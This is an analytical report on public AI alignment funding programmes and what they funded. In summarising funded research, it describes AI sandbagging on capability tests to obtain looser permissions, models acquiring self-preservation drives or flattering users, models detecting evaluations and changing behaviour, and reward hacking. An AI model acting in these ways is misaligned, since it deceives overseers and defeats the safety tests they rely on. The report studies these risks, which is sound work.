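The sociotechnical call opened in October 2025, and CIFAR announced awards totalling over C$1m on 28 March 2026. Each project could receive at most C$140,000 over two years, so at least eight must have been funded. The process took between five and six months, about as long as the Alignment Project took from its launch to publishing its list of winners, although the Canadian grants were much smaller.

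CIFAR awarded C$2.4m in 2025. With the sociotechnical projects and the first year of its four Alignment Project grants, the total is about C$4.1m, or 15 per cent of the C$27m. The total is somewhat lower if the 2025 figure already included the Alignment Project money.

Small grants are a simpler explanation for the low spending than a shortage of good researchers in Canada. CIFAR would have to award 270 grants of C$100,000 to use up C$27m. Each would need an application, a review and an agreement, so a programme that mostly gave grants of this size would spend slowly even if it had plenty of strong applicants. Whether 15 per cent is slow also depends on how many years the budget is meant to last.

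This comparison lacks the number of applications to CIFAR's two calls and the amount CIFAR has paid out. Canada could spend more through the Alignment Project without running another competition, because AISI's staff did most of the selection. But CIFAR offered C$1m, less than 4 per cent of its programme.

The European Union's Frontier AI Initiative opened on 17 November 2026 and has not had time to make an award. It offers only one grant, of €44m, so its outcome will show little about how many alignment teams could use public money.

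### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA gives a single programme director far more control over projects than grant-makers at AISI or NSF had. The director sets a goal, pays teams to work on different parts of it, and may drop a part that no longer seems worthwhile. David Dalrymple designed the £59m Safeguarded AI programme around one idea for making powerful AI safe to use.

Suppose an AI system is to help run a power grid. People would first build a mathematical model of the grid and write down what must never happen, such as overloading a line. The AI would then produce a controller and a proof that it obeys those rules in the model. A much simpler program would check the proof. Engineers could use the controller without understanding or trusting the AI that designed it, as long as the model was accurate and the rules covered everything that mattered.

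ARIA divided the work into three main parts. The first was to develop the mathematics and software for writing models, rules and proofs, the second to train AI systems to use these tools, and the third to try them out in fields such as energy and clinical trials. A smaller group of researchers in economics, law and politics would study how to govern the results.

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards in its theory call, but its *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects. They include Vanessa Kosoy's work on the learning theory of AI safety, which is clearly alignment research. Most of the others come from branches of mathematics and computer science that previously had little to do with alignment. The recipients include teams in Tallinn and Pisa and at least two independent researchers.

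ARIA asked these teams to contribute to one long document defining the languages for the whole programme, rather than simply letting them follow their own interests. This gave mathematicians a well-defined job even if they knew little about AI safety. It also made them dependent on ARIA's plan, because a language for describing safe controllers would be less useful if nobody built the rest of the system.

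At least seven of the theory projects have closed. They may just have reached the end of their grants, since the original £3.5m was for the programme's first year. ARIA's list does not distinguish finished projects from those ARIA ended early.

#### The £18m grant that ARIA cancelled

ARIA wanted one non-profit organisation to host the whole research agenda for the machine-learning part of the programme. It first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Then it opened a competition for a single grant of £18m, almost a third of the programme's budget. ARIA (2025) set a deadline of 1 October and accepted applications from teams that had not taken part in the first phase.

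ARIA stopped the competition close to that deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the competition would most likely have had no winner. Dalrymple had not thought of stopping so late until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed soon afterwards.

Dalrymple attributed the competition's lack of a likely winner to progress in general AI models, rather than to a shortage of good teams. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, and Dalrymple now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the skills that the £18m was meant to develop. Paying a separate team to develop them therefore seemed much less valuable.

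In terms of absorptive capacity, the value of the work, *v*, had fallen. The same teams could have hired the same people and produced the same research, but ARIA no longer thought the results would be worth £18m. A field can lose absorptive capacity this way even while it gains researchers.

This explanation is fairly convincing, because ARIA stopped so close to the deadline that it had probably not reviewed the full proposals in depth. But it had seen the teams from the first phase, so doubts about them may have contributed. The conditions were also demanding, as ARIA required strong governance and security as well as technical skill, and only one organisation could win. Resolution's founders later wrote that the field had too few experienced people to lead new organisations, and this grant would have needed such people.

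Dalrymple's forecast had some support. In its revised plan for the programme, ARIA cited an experiment in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists without human help, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Rewriting existing software is easier in some ways than proving that a new controller is safe, but general progress of this kind could make a specialised training effort redundant.

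The forecast does not apply to alignment research in general. ARIA's method depends on a simple program that checks the AI's proofs, so a more capable AI makes the method more useful even if nobody fully trusts that AI. Most alignment research tries to make the AI itself more trustworthy. Greater capability does not automatically help with that, though it may make the work more urgent, as Irving argued when AISI launched the Alignment Project.

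#### Where the programme went next

ARIA widened the programme's work on tools for models and proofs instead of training its own AI systems. It also turned towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a firewall, mathematically proven to work as intended, that could protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Researchers can test such software much sooner than a new way of running a power grid, and Dalrymple wanted results quickly because AI was advancing so fast.

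This made the programme less directly about alignment, because a good firewall keeps out both human and AI attackers and would be worth having even if every AI were aligned. The tools could still make reward hacking harder, because an AI that must prove its program correct in every case can't succeed just by gaming a set of tests. ARIA plans to release the tools freely and hopes AI companies will use them in training.

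ARIA also turned the programme's part on practical uses into a new part called Applications. In a later notice, ARIA said that Dalrymple would become a technical adviser and introduced Nora Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist, apparently as its new leader.

The first call under the new plan opened in May 2026. ARIA wanted some teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs and another team to attack it. That call has closed, but ARIA has not named the winners on its main programme page. It has since opened a rolling call for teams that build software. These teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter. It says it expects to fund only a few of these projects and may make no awards in a given quarter.

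It therefore has no set number of places to fill. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the same approach for Scaling Trust, a related programme with nearly £50m. ARIA has started with a small group of teams and will add others every quarter, partly to fill gaps that the first teams reveal.

It is not clear how much of the £59m ARIA has committed. The theory and software calls had a combined budget of up to £17.7m, or 30 per cent of the total, and ARIA has also paid for the first phase of the machine-learning competition, the governance research and some applications. The cancelled £18m could fund five to nine cybersecurity teams at £2m to £3.5m each, but ARIA has not said that it will use the money this way.

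### How do these programmes compare with AISI's?

The table leaves out what each funder has paid its grantees, because no total is known for any of these programmes. "Not found" means the figure may exist in records that are hard to trace.

| Programme | Announced | Applications | Projects funded | Awarded | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants | up to £8.5m | over 300 | 20 | at most £4m | no second phase found |
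| AISI, Challenge Fund | £5m | over 100 in three months | not found | not found | closed in August 2025, apparently early |
| AISI, Alignment Project | £15m, later £27m | over 800 | 60 | about £27m | no second round in 2026 |
| NSF, first round | $10m | not found | 11 | $10.9m | none known |
| NSF, second round | $10m | not found | at least 1 | not found | no third round found |
| CIFAR programme | C$27m | not found | more than 12 | about C$4m by March 2026 | none known |
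| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | not found | at least 18 in theory | not found | £18m grant cancelled, new focus on cybersecurity |

Most of the differences between these programmes come from their design. Application numbers, for example, would be hard to compare even if every funder released them, because the rules for applying differed. NSF accepted only American institutions, required full proposals, and let each researcher take part in only one per deadline.

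Programme design also explains much of the difference in how long grants last. An NSF foundation grant provides at most about $267,000 a year. An average Alignment Project grant would provide about $300,000 a year if it lasted two years, so the two could support teams of similar size. But NSF allowed three or four years, long enough for a professor to hire and keep a doctoral student, whereas AISI recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly.

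Spending on a long grant can look slow in a funder's accounts even when it is on schedule. Vamvoudakis's 36-month grant had run for 26 months by the end of November 2026, so about 28 per cent of the money would still be unspent if the team spent at a steady rate.

NSF mostly funded research on robots and vehicles, but this does not show that American universities lacked alignment researchers. Some may have applied and been rejected, and others may have thought that a call for precise guarantees was not meant for them. When AISI explicitly invited applications for alignment research two years later, it received over 800, but by then language models were much more capable and far more people were interested in alignment.

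The supply of researchers is easier to judge when a funder makes more awards than it planned, as NSF did in its first round and ARIA did in the theory part of its programme. Both had set their expected numbers before they saw any applications and could have stopped at those numbers, so they seem to have found enough proposals of the kind they wanted, at least at budgets of around $10m and £3.5m. ARIA's result is evidence about mathematicians and computer scientists who can move into AI safety when given a clear task. There may be many more of them than experienced alignment researchers.

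A shortage of suitable organisations may have limited ARIA's £18m grant. ARIA needed one organisation that could recruit a machine-learning team, keep its work secure and run a large research programme, and very few may have qualified. AISI, by contrast, could divide a larger sum among 60 teams, mostly backed by universities. If Dalrymple had still wanted the research as much as before and found no suitable host, that would have been strong evidence of a shortage. But the goal changed before ARIA chose a winner, so the competition did not test whether there was one.

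## How good were the funded projects, and the ones turned away?

The Alignment Project funded researchers with strong records, and one team has already published a result that AI developers can use. But most of the 60 projects are too recent to judge, and AISI has released nothing that would let outsiders compare them with the proposals it rejected. Experiments with medical research grants suggest that the best rejected proposals were probably about as good as the weakest funded ones.

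### What would count as evidence?

Reviewers' scores and teams' track records are available when funding is decided. But scores only predict how good a project will be, and a good record in economics is weaker evidence of ability in alignment research. Published results usually take a year or more. The most convincing sign that a project was useful would be an AI developer changing how it trains a model, or a regulator changing a rule, because of the project, but that takes even longer.

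To learn whether a larger budget would have bought good research, someone would have to follow the 41 teams that AISI shortlisted and then turned down, find out which did the work anyway, and compare it with the winners' work. Even excellent results from the winners would not show this on their own.

| Evidence | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores | not published | not published |
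| Teams' records | public | public |
| Published results | a few papers | at least one report |
| Use by developers or regulators | none found | none found |
| Comparison with rejected proposals | none found | none found |

AISI probably knows much more than it has published. It holds the reviewers' assessments and the teams' milestone reports, and it requires Challenge Fund grantees to report progress against financial and other performance measures. AISI could publish just the average scores of the 60 winners and the 41 others, which would be informative without embarrassing any one team.

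### Who won the Alignment Project's grants?

The table below lists 11 of the 60 projects. AISI presented the first three as examples of the fund's range, and Brooks described the four Canadian ones. Two more come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the ELLIS Institute announced its own project. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the last project in the table.

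| Researchers | Institution | Field | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio's team | LawZero | machine learning | Can an AI predict honestly without having goals? |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Yale, MIT | economics | What rules would make an AI with unknown goals behave well? |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford | physics | Can developers predict where training will lead? |
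| Zhijing Jin | Toronto | game theory | What can anyone guarantee when several AI agents work together? |
| Linglong Kong | Alberta | statistics | Can corrective training reliably remove bad behaviour? |
| Yonatan Kahn | Toronto | physics | Do models learn the real causes behind their data? |
| Bei Jiang | Alberta | statistics | How often do very rare failures happen? |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | mathematical modelling | How can training produce a dangerous system? |
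| John Duchi and colleagues | Stanford | statistics | What data would make agents reflect people's honest preferences? |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute | machine learning | Can models tell when someone is testing them? |
| Baines and colleagues | Arcadia Impact | machine learning | Do values that a model learns from documents last? |

Universities lead eight of the 11 projects, including three at Stanford. Only three of the projects come from machine learning groups, while the rest belong to statistics, economics, physics and neighbouring fields. The sample may exaggerate the share of prominent professors, because AISI chose three of the projects to showcase and universities tend to publicise their best-known researchers.

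At least three of the teams had worked on AI safety before. LawZero exists to work on AI safety, and Abdelnabi had published research in 2025 on models that detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Open Philanthropy had listed Ganguli, under interpretability, among the recipients of an earlier $15.7m round of alignment grants. One of the optimiser project's two leaders already had a history in alignment, though the project looks like physicists moving into the field.

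### LawZero's Scientist AI

Developers first train today's chatbots to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people like. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that both steps can give a system goals that nobody chose. It may pick up a human drive such as self-preservation, or learn to flatter its users.

They propose a "Predictor" that only estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Before training, another program would label most text as a claim somebody made. If a website states that a herbal pill cures insomnia, the training data would record only that the website made this claim on a certain date. The Predictor would then have to explain the claim, and "the website sells the pill" may be a better explanation than "the pill works".

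Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Rewarding a system for pleasing users may teach it to manipulate them. Scoring the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data avoids that incentive. Separate code would handle any actions. It would first use the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and would not take the action if the risk was too high.

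Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get a harmful plan past the safety check, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As a rough illustration, suppose this required 20 specific errors, and a Predictor without goals made each one independently one time in ten. All 20 would occur together about once in 100 billion billion attempts.

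Bengio and colleagues' argument depends mainly on harmful patterns of error being rare in a trained neural network, even though many errors there can have the same cause. They give reasons to expect this but do not prove it. They describe what the program that labels the text must do, but do not supply one. Their argument does not cover misuse of an honest Predictor or harm from its honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that it does not cover larger agents that someone builds around the Predictor, and mentions experiments that could test the assumptions.

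The project is clearly relevant to alignment, since it aims to design a system that would not try to do anything dangerous. Whether AI companies would adopt it is much less certain, because they would have to give up training methods that make their agents useful. LawZero also has a more modest use in mind, in which the Predictor checks what other companies' models are about to do and blocks harmful actions.

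It is hard to tell how much of this work AISI's grant paid for, because Bengio and colleagues had published the basic design in 2025, before AISI chose its winners. The paper is therefore good evidence of the team's ability, but weaker evidence of what the grant added.

### Rules for an AI whose goals are unknown

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who have private information. An auctioneer, for example, doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder, but can choose rules that give bidders a reason to reveal it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the same approach to an AI whose goals and abilities its user doesn't know. They credit an Alignment Project grant, so the paper is a direct result of the fund.

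They start from the premise that an AI can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. Researchers call deliberate poor performance on a test "sandbagging". A company that tests a model before deciding what to let it do has to allow for that possibility.

If more capable models are also better aligned, the company can safely give broad permissions to any model that performs well. A capable, well-aligned model has no reason to hide its ability, and a weak, badly aligned one can't pass the test. The company does as well as if it knew each model's goals. But if more capable models are worse aligned, the company would want to restrict strong models more tightly, and a strong model would then do badly on purpose to get a weak model's permissions. Testing would then be useless, and the company's best option would be to set the same limits for every model. AI companies that base permissions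 on test results are therefore relying on an assumption about how alignment changes with capability.

The mathematics is deliberately simple. The right action is a number *θ*, the AI chooses a number *a*, and the human's payoff is −(*a* − *θ*)². The AI's payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. If a company needs 10 servers and the AI's bias is 3, the AI buys 13 and the human's loss is 9. In this setting Bergemann and colleagues also construct a set of reward rules for a weak AI that supervises a stronger one. The weak AI does best, whatever its own bias, by picking the rule that leads the strong AI to do exactly what the human wants.

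That result holds only if the weak AI can see the strong one's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, and if both respond to rewards as perfectly rational agents would. Real models may not meet either condition. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples "deliberately stylized" and hope they will lead to more serious empirical work. One author, Andrew Koh, is also affiliated with Google DeepMind, which may help the ideas reach a developer. AISI also expected the project to study how designers could use an AI's memory to shape its behaviour, but none of the paper's five examples covers this.

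### Predictable optimisers

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. The usual ones work like a ball that rolls downhill and loses speed to friction. They find good solutions, but nobody can predict which one they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed a frictionless alternative, Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), in which the ball gets heavier as the loss falls, so it slows down near good solutions while its total energy stays the same.

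Physicists know a lot about systems that conserve energy. If an ECD run mixes thoroughly enough, the probability that it ends at a particular set of parameters *Θ* follows a known formula:

*p*(*Θ*) ∝ (*F*(*Θ*) − *F*₀)^(−*ηd*/2)

Here *F* is the loss, *F*₀ is a guess at the lowest possible loss, *d* is the number of parameters and *η* is a setting the developer chooses. AISI hopes developers could use this predictability to steer training towards aligned solutions.

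ECD used to do badly on transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) identified a likely cause. Certain parts of a transformer can be rotated together without changing its output, and ECD wastes energy on these rotations. The parameters involved make up only about 0.5 per cent of the model. When Silverstein and colleagues added fixed biases that broke this symmetry, ECD became competitive with SOAP, a leading optimiser that needs more memory.

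They tested this on models with 124 million parameters, about one nine-hundredth the size of the largest model Baines and colleagues used. They posted the paper before AISI announced its awards, and credited funding from Simons rather than AISI. The paper is best understood as preparation for the project, which is supposed to test ECD at a larger scale.

The connection with alignment is the weakest of the three. The formula depends only on the loss, so a parameter setting that produces an honest model is as probable as one that produces a deceptive model with the same training loss. To favour the honest model, researchers would need to find some other difference between the two that affects the optimiser. The project's researchers plan to examine whether this is possible, and it may well not be.

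### Why pay outsiders?

In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, AISI wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community underrated. An extra team will probably add more in a neglected area than in a crowded one. AISI also organised its research questions by discipline, so that an economist could go straight to the economics questions.

Bei Jiang's project at Alberta is a good example of what an outsider can contribute. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 conversations has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the model would do it about 1,000 times in a billion conversations. Statisticians have standard tools for estimating the probability of such rare events, but few people use them to test language models, so Jiang could do useful work by applying existing methods.

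On AISI's page for the fund, two of the fund's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, endorse theoretical research into provable guarantees. They argue that safety measures have to withstand strong pressure, such as deliberate attacks. A method that passes a thousand tests may still have a loophole that a capable system or a determined attacker could find.

The main objection is that some of this work is far from present AI systems. When the fund opened, a forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called its research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". Bergemann and colleagues study perfectly rational agents, and Kahn plans to generate training data from simulated particle physics. If AI keeps improving quickly, a theory that takes five years to reach practice may arrive too late. Professors may also relabel their existing work as alignment research, and a funder that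 wants newcomers will find this hard to detect.

The objection is stronger against some projects than others. The ELLIS team studies whether models can detect when someone is testing them, which affects how far today's safety tests can be trusted. Some of the theory could also be tested soon. For example, researchers could train several models to hide an ability and check whether the rules that Bergemann and colleagues recommend lead the models to reveal it. An experiment like this in the economists' next paper would be a good sign that paying outsiders is working.

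### What have the grants produced so far?

The most useful early result is a negative one from Baines and colleagues, whose work Coefficient Giving also helped to fund. They studied alignment midtraining, in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave before teaching it specific tasks. Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour for every situation, so they hope the model will learn the underlying values and apply them to unfamiliar cases.

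To test this, the team invented a shipping business in which a model chooses one of five ships for each trade route. The model could follow a charter of seven rules or pick the most profitable ship. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the charter. Then they gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the right ship under the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

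The effect was fragile. When the team replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. But in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

Baines and colleagues also checked whether models would follow rules they had read about but never practised. They trained the models to follow five of the seven rules and tested them on the other two. Reading about the charter improved compliance with these two rules, but by much too little to rely on. GLM-4.5-Air's compliance rose from 19 to 53 per cent, and the smaller Gemma-3-27B's rose from 26 to 37 per cent.

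The experiment is well designed. It includes control models and several model sizes, and the business is fictional, so the models can't already have learned its rules elsewhere. The main weakness is that AI companies may do midtraining differently. The team also shortened the later training stages, and acknowledges that its methods may not match current practice at the leading companies. But a company could fairly easily repeat the test with its own methods.

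This result came out about seven months after AISI announced the grants. Producing it required a team that could already run large training experiments, and one of its authors works at Resolution. Newcomers will probably take longer to produce comparable work, so the first year's results may make grants to established alignment groups look better than they will in the long run.

The Systemic AI Safety Grants should have more results to report, because their 12 months were due to end in February 2026. The geolocation project has led to at least one publication, Privacy International's report. AISI does not appear to have published a collection of final reports. In May 2026 its grants page still listed all 20 projects as under way and gave no results, so either some projects were running late or AISI had not updated the page.

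Papers are also a poor measure of many of these projects. According to AISI's list, Carl Macrae at Nottingham is developing ways to investigate and learn from AI safety incidents, and a team at Imperial College London is building a framework for running AI models on confidential data. The incident project will have succeeded if regulators or companies adopt its methods, even if few academics cite it. Judging the projects this way would require asking hospitals, regulators and companies whether they use the results, and no public evaluation of this kind has been found.

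### Could reviewers tell the 60th proposal from the 61st?

Grant reviewers probably cannot tell good applications from great ones. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They studied 43 reviewers' ratings and written comments on 25 real applications. Reviewers of the same application did not agree about its quality, so its score depended largely on who reviewed it.

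Each reviewer was fairly consistent, giving worse scores to applications in which they had found more weaknesses. But some reviewers marked more harshly than others, so an application could get a good score from one and a mediocre score from another even if both found the same number of weaknesses.

This finding has an important limit, because NIH eventually funded every application in the experiment, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers therefore had to separate good applications from excellent ones, which is much harder than spotting bad ones. But this can't fully explain the low agreement, since agreement was also low in another experiment, where 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, half of which NIH had turned down.

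Discussion among reviewers doesn't necessarily make panels more consistent with one another. Biocompare reported earlier research by the same group in which reviewers' conversations increased the disagreement between panels. A panel may settle on a shared view that another panel would not have reached.

Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that good scores were a weak guide to what a grant would produce. It also cites an analysis of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions. A quarter of the Alignment Project's 101 final decisions would be about 25.

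AISI's reviewers may have judged proposals better or worse than NIH's. Medical researchers have had decades to settle what a good study looks like, whereas alignment researchers still disagree about which problems matter, so reviewers from different schools of thought could disagree even more than NIH's. But AISI's research sponsors worked in one team and probably shared many opinions. That would make their judgements more consistent, though they could also have overlooked the same things.

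To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that 30 per cent of the variance reflects real differences in quality, while the rest comes from the choice of reviewer and luck. If the 60th proposal scores one point more than the 61st, the chance that it is really better is only about 52 per cent. With a 20-point gap between two proposals, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. The panel's ranking would therefore help distinguish the top proposals from the bottom ones, but would be of very little use near the cutoff.

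In this model, if AISI had funded the 60 highest-scoring proposals out of 101, a randomly chosen rejected proposal would be better than a randomly chosen winner about a quarter of the time. The 41 rejected proposals would still be weaker on average. The extra £12m paid for projects that OpenAI described as already vetted. These were probably not much worse than the weakest projects the original £15m would have covered. The model would be misleading if the panel had found serious flaws in most of the 41.

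For this reason some researchers recommend a partial lottery, like the one AISI said it might hold for the systemic grants. A lottery would also allow a fair comparison between winners and rejected teams. Only chance would separate the two groups near the cutoff, so any large difference in what they later produced would be due to the money.

### The 700 rejected at the first stage

The case for near-misses does not apply to most of the roughly 700 applications that AISI rejected based on a short form. Researchers generally agree that peer review can separate sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, even if it can't rank the sound ones well. The 800 applications must have varied much more in quality than the shortlisted ones did, because anyone with an idea and a host organisation could apply.

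Reviewers can rank applications more reliably when their quality varies more. If the standard deviation of real quality were twice as large among all 800 applications as among the 101, and luck added as much variation to the scores as before, about 63 per cent of the variance in scores would reflect real differences, instead of 30 per cent. But the sponsors had only the short forms and a week to read them, so luck probably played a larger part.

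The first stage also had a cutoff, and the applications just below it were probably about as good as those just above. But nobody outside AISI knows how many were close. There could have been 20 or 200, depending on how steeply quality fell after the 101st application.

Even AISI can't compare the rejected applicants fairly with the winners, because the shortlisted teams had a sponsor's help with their proposals. Some of the rejected ideas might have become good projects with the same help. To test this, AISI could pick 30 rejected applications at random, give those teams a sponsor for four weeks, and send their proposals to a panel along with the shortlisted ones, without saying which teams had originally been rejected.

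## How much can application counts say about the money the field could use?

The number of applications is a poor guide to how much money a field could use, because it depends heavily on how easy it is to apply. AISI would have needed about £360m to fund every application to the Alignment Project, but only about £45m to fund everyone on its shortlist. The smaller figure is probably much closer to what alignment researchers could have used well at the time.

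### An estimate from the Alignment Project

Each project would cost £450,000 if the whole £27m was cash, all of it went to the 60 winners, and every other applicant needed as much as the average winner.

| Projects | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the original £15m | 33 | £15m |
| Funded | 60 | £27m |
| Shortlisted | 101 | about £45m |
| All applications | over 800 | over £360m |

The last figure would be right only if AISI had wrongly rejected nearly all of the roughly 700 applications that missed the shortlist. Specialists thought the 101 shortlisted teams' plans were worth weeks of their own time, and AISI expected winners to start within about a month of a decision. The total cost of those plans is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how much money people already able to do the work could use in the short run.

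It could still be too high or too low. Let *a* be the average cost of a project, *q* the share of the 41 unfunded shortlisted proposals that were good enough to fund, and *r* the share of the 700 earlier rejections that were. The cost of all the good projects is then

*a* × (60 + 41*q* + 700*r*)

| Assumptions | *a* | *q* | *r* | Cost of good projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5m of the fund was computing credits, and the panel rejected all 41 on quality | £367,000 | 0 | 0 | £22m |
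| Half of the 41 were good enough, and the first stage missed a few good ideas | £450,000 | 50% | 2% | £43m |
| All 41 were good enough, and the first stage missed many good ideas | £450,000 | 100% | 10% | £77m |

These values are guesses, but the formula shows which matter most. Counting all 41 as good enough, rather than none, raises the total by about £18m. Raising *r* by just six percentage points has the same effect, because so many applications failed at the first stage. The sponsors read those forms in about a week, so an error of that size is quite possible.

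The average cost per project is uncertain too. If each project cost about £300,000, as Irving's appeal implied, the whole shortlist would cost only about £30m.

The formula also leaves out good teams that never applied. The call was open for six weeks in August and early September, when many academics are on holiday. Other researchers may have had a good question but no way to study it yet. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, give the example of someone who wants to know how well AI-driven news systems serve a small language. Without a dataset or an agreed measure of success, that researcher would need a year of preparation and would lose to a rival who studies English. The same problem applies to alignment, since AISI required a feasible plan and a team that already had the skills. The field may also be able to use small preparatory grants, which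 AISI's call did not offer.

All of these totals are for one round of projects lasting up to two years. If every project on the shortlist lasted two years, £45m would be about £22m a year. AISI couldn't have expected another 101 equally good proposals six months later, because many of the best teams would have been busy with projects from the first round.

### Do other calls turn away as many people?

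A low success rate doesn't by itself show that a field is short of money, since the call may just have been popular. Several calls with little in common have had almost the same success rate as the Alignment Project.

| Call | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Alignment Project | over 800 | 60 | at most 7.5% |
| AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants | over 300 | 20 | under 7% |
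| Australian Department of Defence, policy grants, 2026 | 199 | 15 | 7.5% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |

The Australian scheme funds studies of subjects such as regional deterrence and alliances in the Indo-Pacific. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Strategic Policy Grants Program announcement* (2026), the 199 applicants asked for a total of A$66.5m, about A$334,000 each. Few people would conclude from this that strategic studies could make good use of 13 times as many grants, and the same success rate in alignment does not support that conclusion on its own either.

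The blog Astral Codex Ten runs ACX Grants, a scheme that funds many kinds of project. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) gives reasons for the scheme's 612 rejections. The organisers turned down some good ideas because they couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had conflicts of interest or ran out of money, and turned down other good ideas that didn't suit the scheme. A rejection may therefore reflect the funder's limits as much as the applicant's, and AISI's rejections probably also had mixed causes.

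Success rates at general research funders have been falling. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, awards half as many grants as it did seven years earlier and receives over 80 per cent more applications, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Its success rate must therefore have dropped by about 72 per cent. After the same drop, a scheme that once funded 30 of every 100 applications would fund about eight, which is close to the Alignment Project's rate.

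The cut in the number of grants accounts for slightly more of this fall than the growth in applications. Each on its own, the cut would have lowered the rate by 50 per cent and the extra applications would have lowered it by about 44 per cent. The two are also connected, because tighter finances put more pressure on researchers to win the grants that remain, as Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*. Some of AISI's applicants may have come to alignment because their usual funders were turning them down. They may be good researchers, but they could lose interest in alignment when their own field's funding recovers.

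### What pushes up the number of applications?

The length of the first form probably affects the number of applications more than anything else. Suppose a team needs two days to write the 1,200 words that AISI asked for. With an average chance of success, its expected grant money is about £34,000 (7.5 per cent of £450,000). Even a team that puts its chances at one in 200 can expect £2,250, so it has good reason to apply. If the first stage had required a full proposal and a month of work, many of the weaker teams would not have applied, but the field could have used just as much money.

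Some teams apply more than once, which AISI allowed. If 200 teams submitted two applications each and 400 submitted one, the 800 applications would have come from 600 teams, and up to 10 per cent of those teams would have won a grant.

Several teams can also name the same person in their bids. If four teams each name a well-known alignment researcher as a half-time partner, at most two of the projects can go ahead as written, even if all four proposals are excellent. Adding up the four budgets would overstate how much money the field could use, because together they include twice as much of the researcher's time as is available. The error is likely to be largest in a small field, where many teams want the same few experts.

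Established researchers may also relabel work they already do. An economist who has spent ten years on contracts and incentives can describe the next paper as a study of incentives for AI agents. The number of applications therefore doesn't show how many propose new lines of research.

Funders can also reduce the number of applications by limiting who can apply or how often. UKRI plans to do this more often where it expects high volumes. Salmon notes that in one recent UKRI competition each research organisation could lead only one bid. If AISI had set that limit for the Alignment Project, its 466 applicant institutions could have submitted at most 466 applications. With 60 winners, the success rate would have been about 13 per cent instead of 7.5, even though researchers' ability to use the money would have been the same. The limit would also have excluded good projects, since Stanford alone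 has three of the winning teams.

### Applications written with AI

Generative AI has made it much quicker to write an application. In UKRI's announcement of changes to grant assessment, its chief executive, Ian Chapman, said generative AI was among the technologies transforming how people develop applications. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* reported growing concern that generative AI had significantly increased the number and quality of applications.

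AI can help a mathematician who writes poor English to explain a good idea clearly, which helps reviewers to find it. But a careful, well-organised proposal used to be some evidence that the team had thought hard about the project, and AI can now write one for a team that hasn't. Even before AI, reviewers were unreliable at telling excellent ideas from good ones. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, argued that AI agents were making funding panels' claim to be able to do this "increasingly hollow", according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*.

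The Alignment Project's short application form was particularly easy to fill in with AI. No public estimate of how many applicants did so has been found. The share was probably larger than for the systemic safety grants nine months earlier, because the models had improved, so better writing tools may explain some of the rise from 300 applications to 800.

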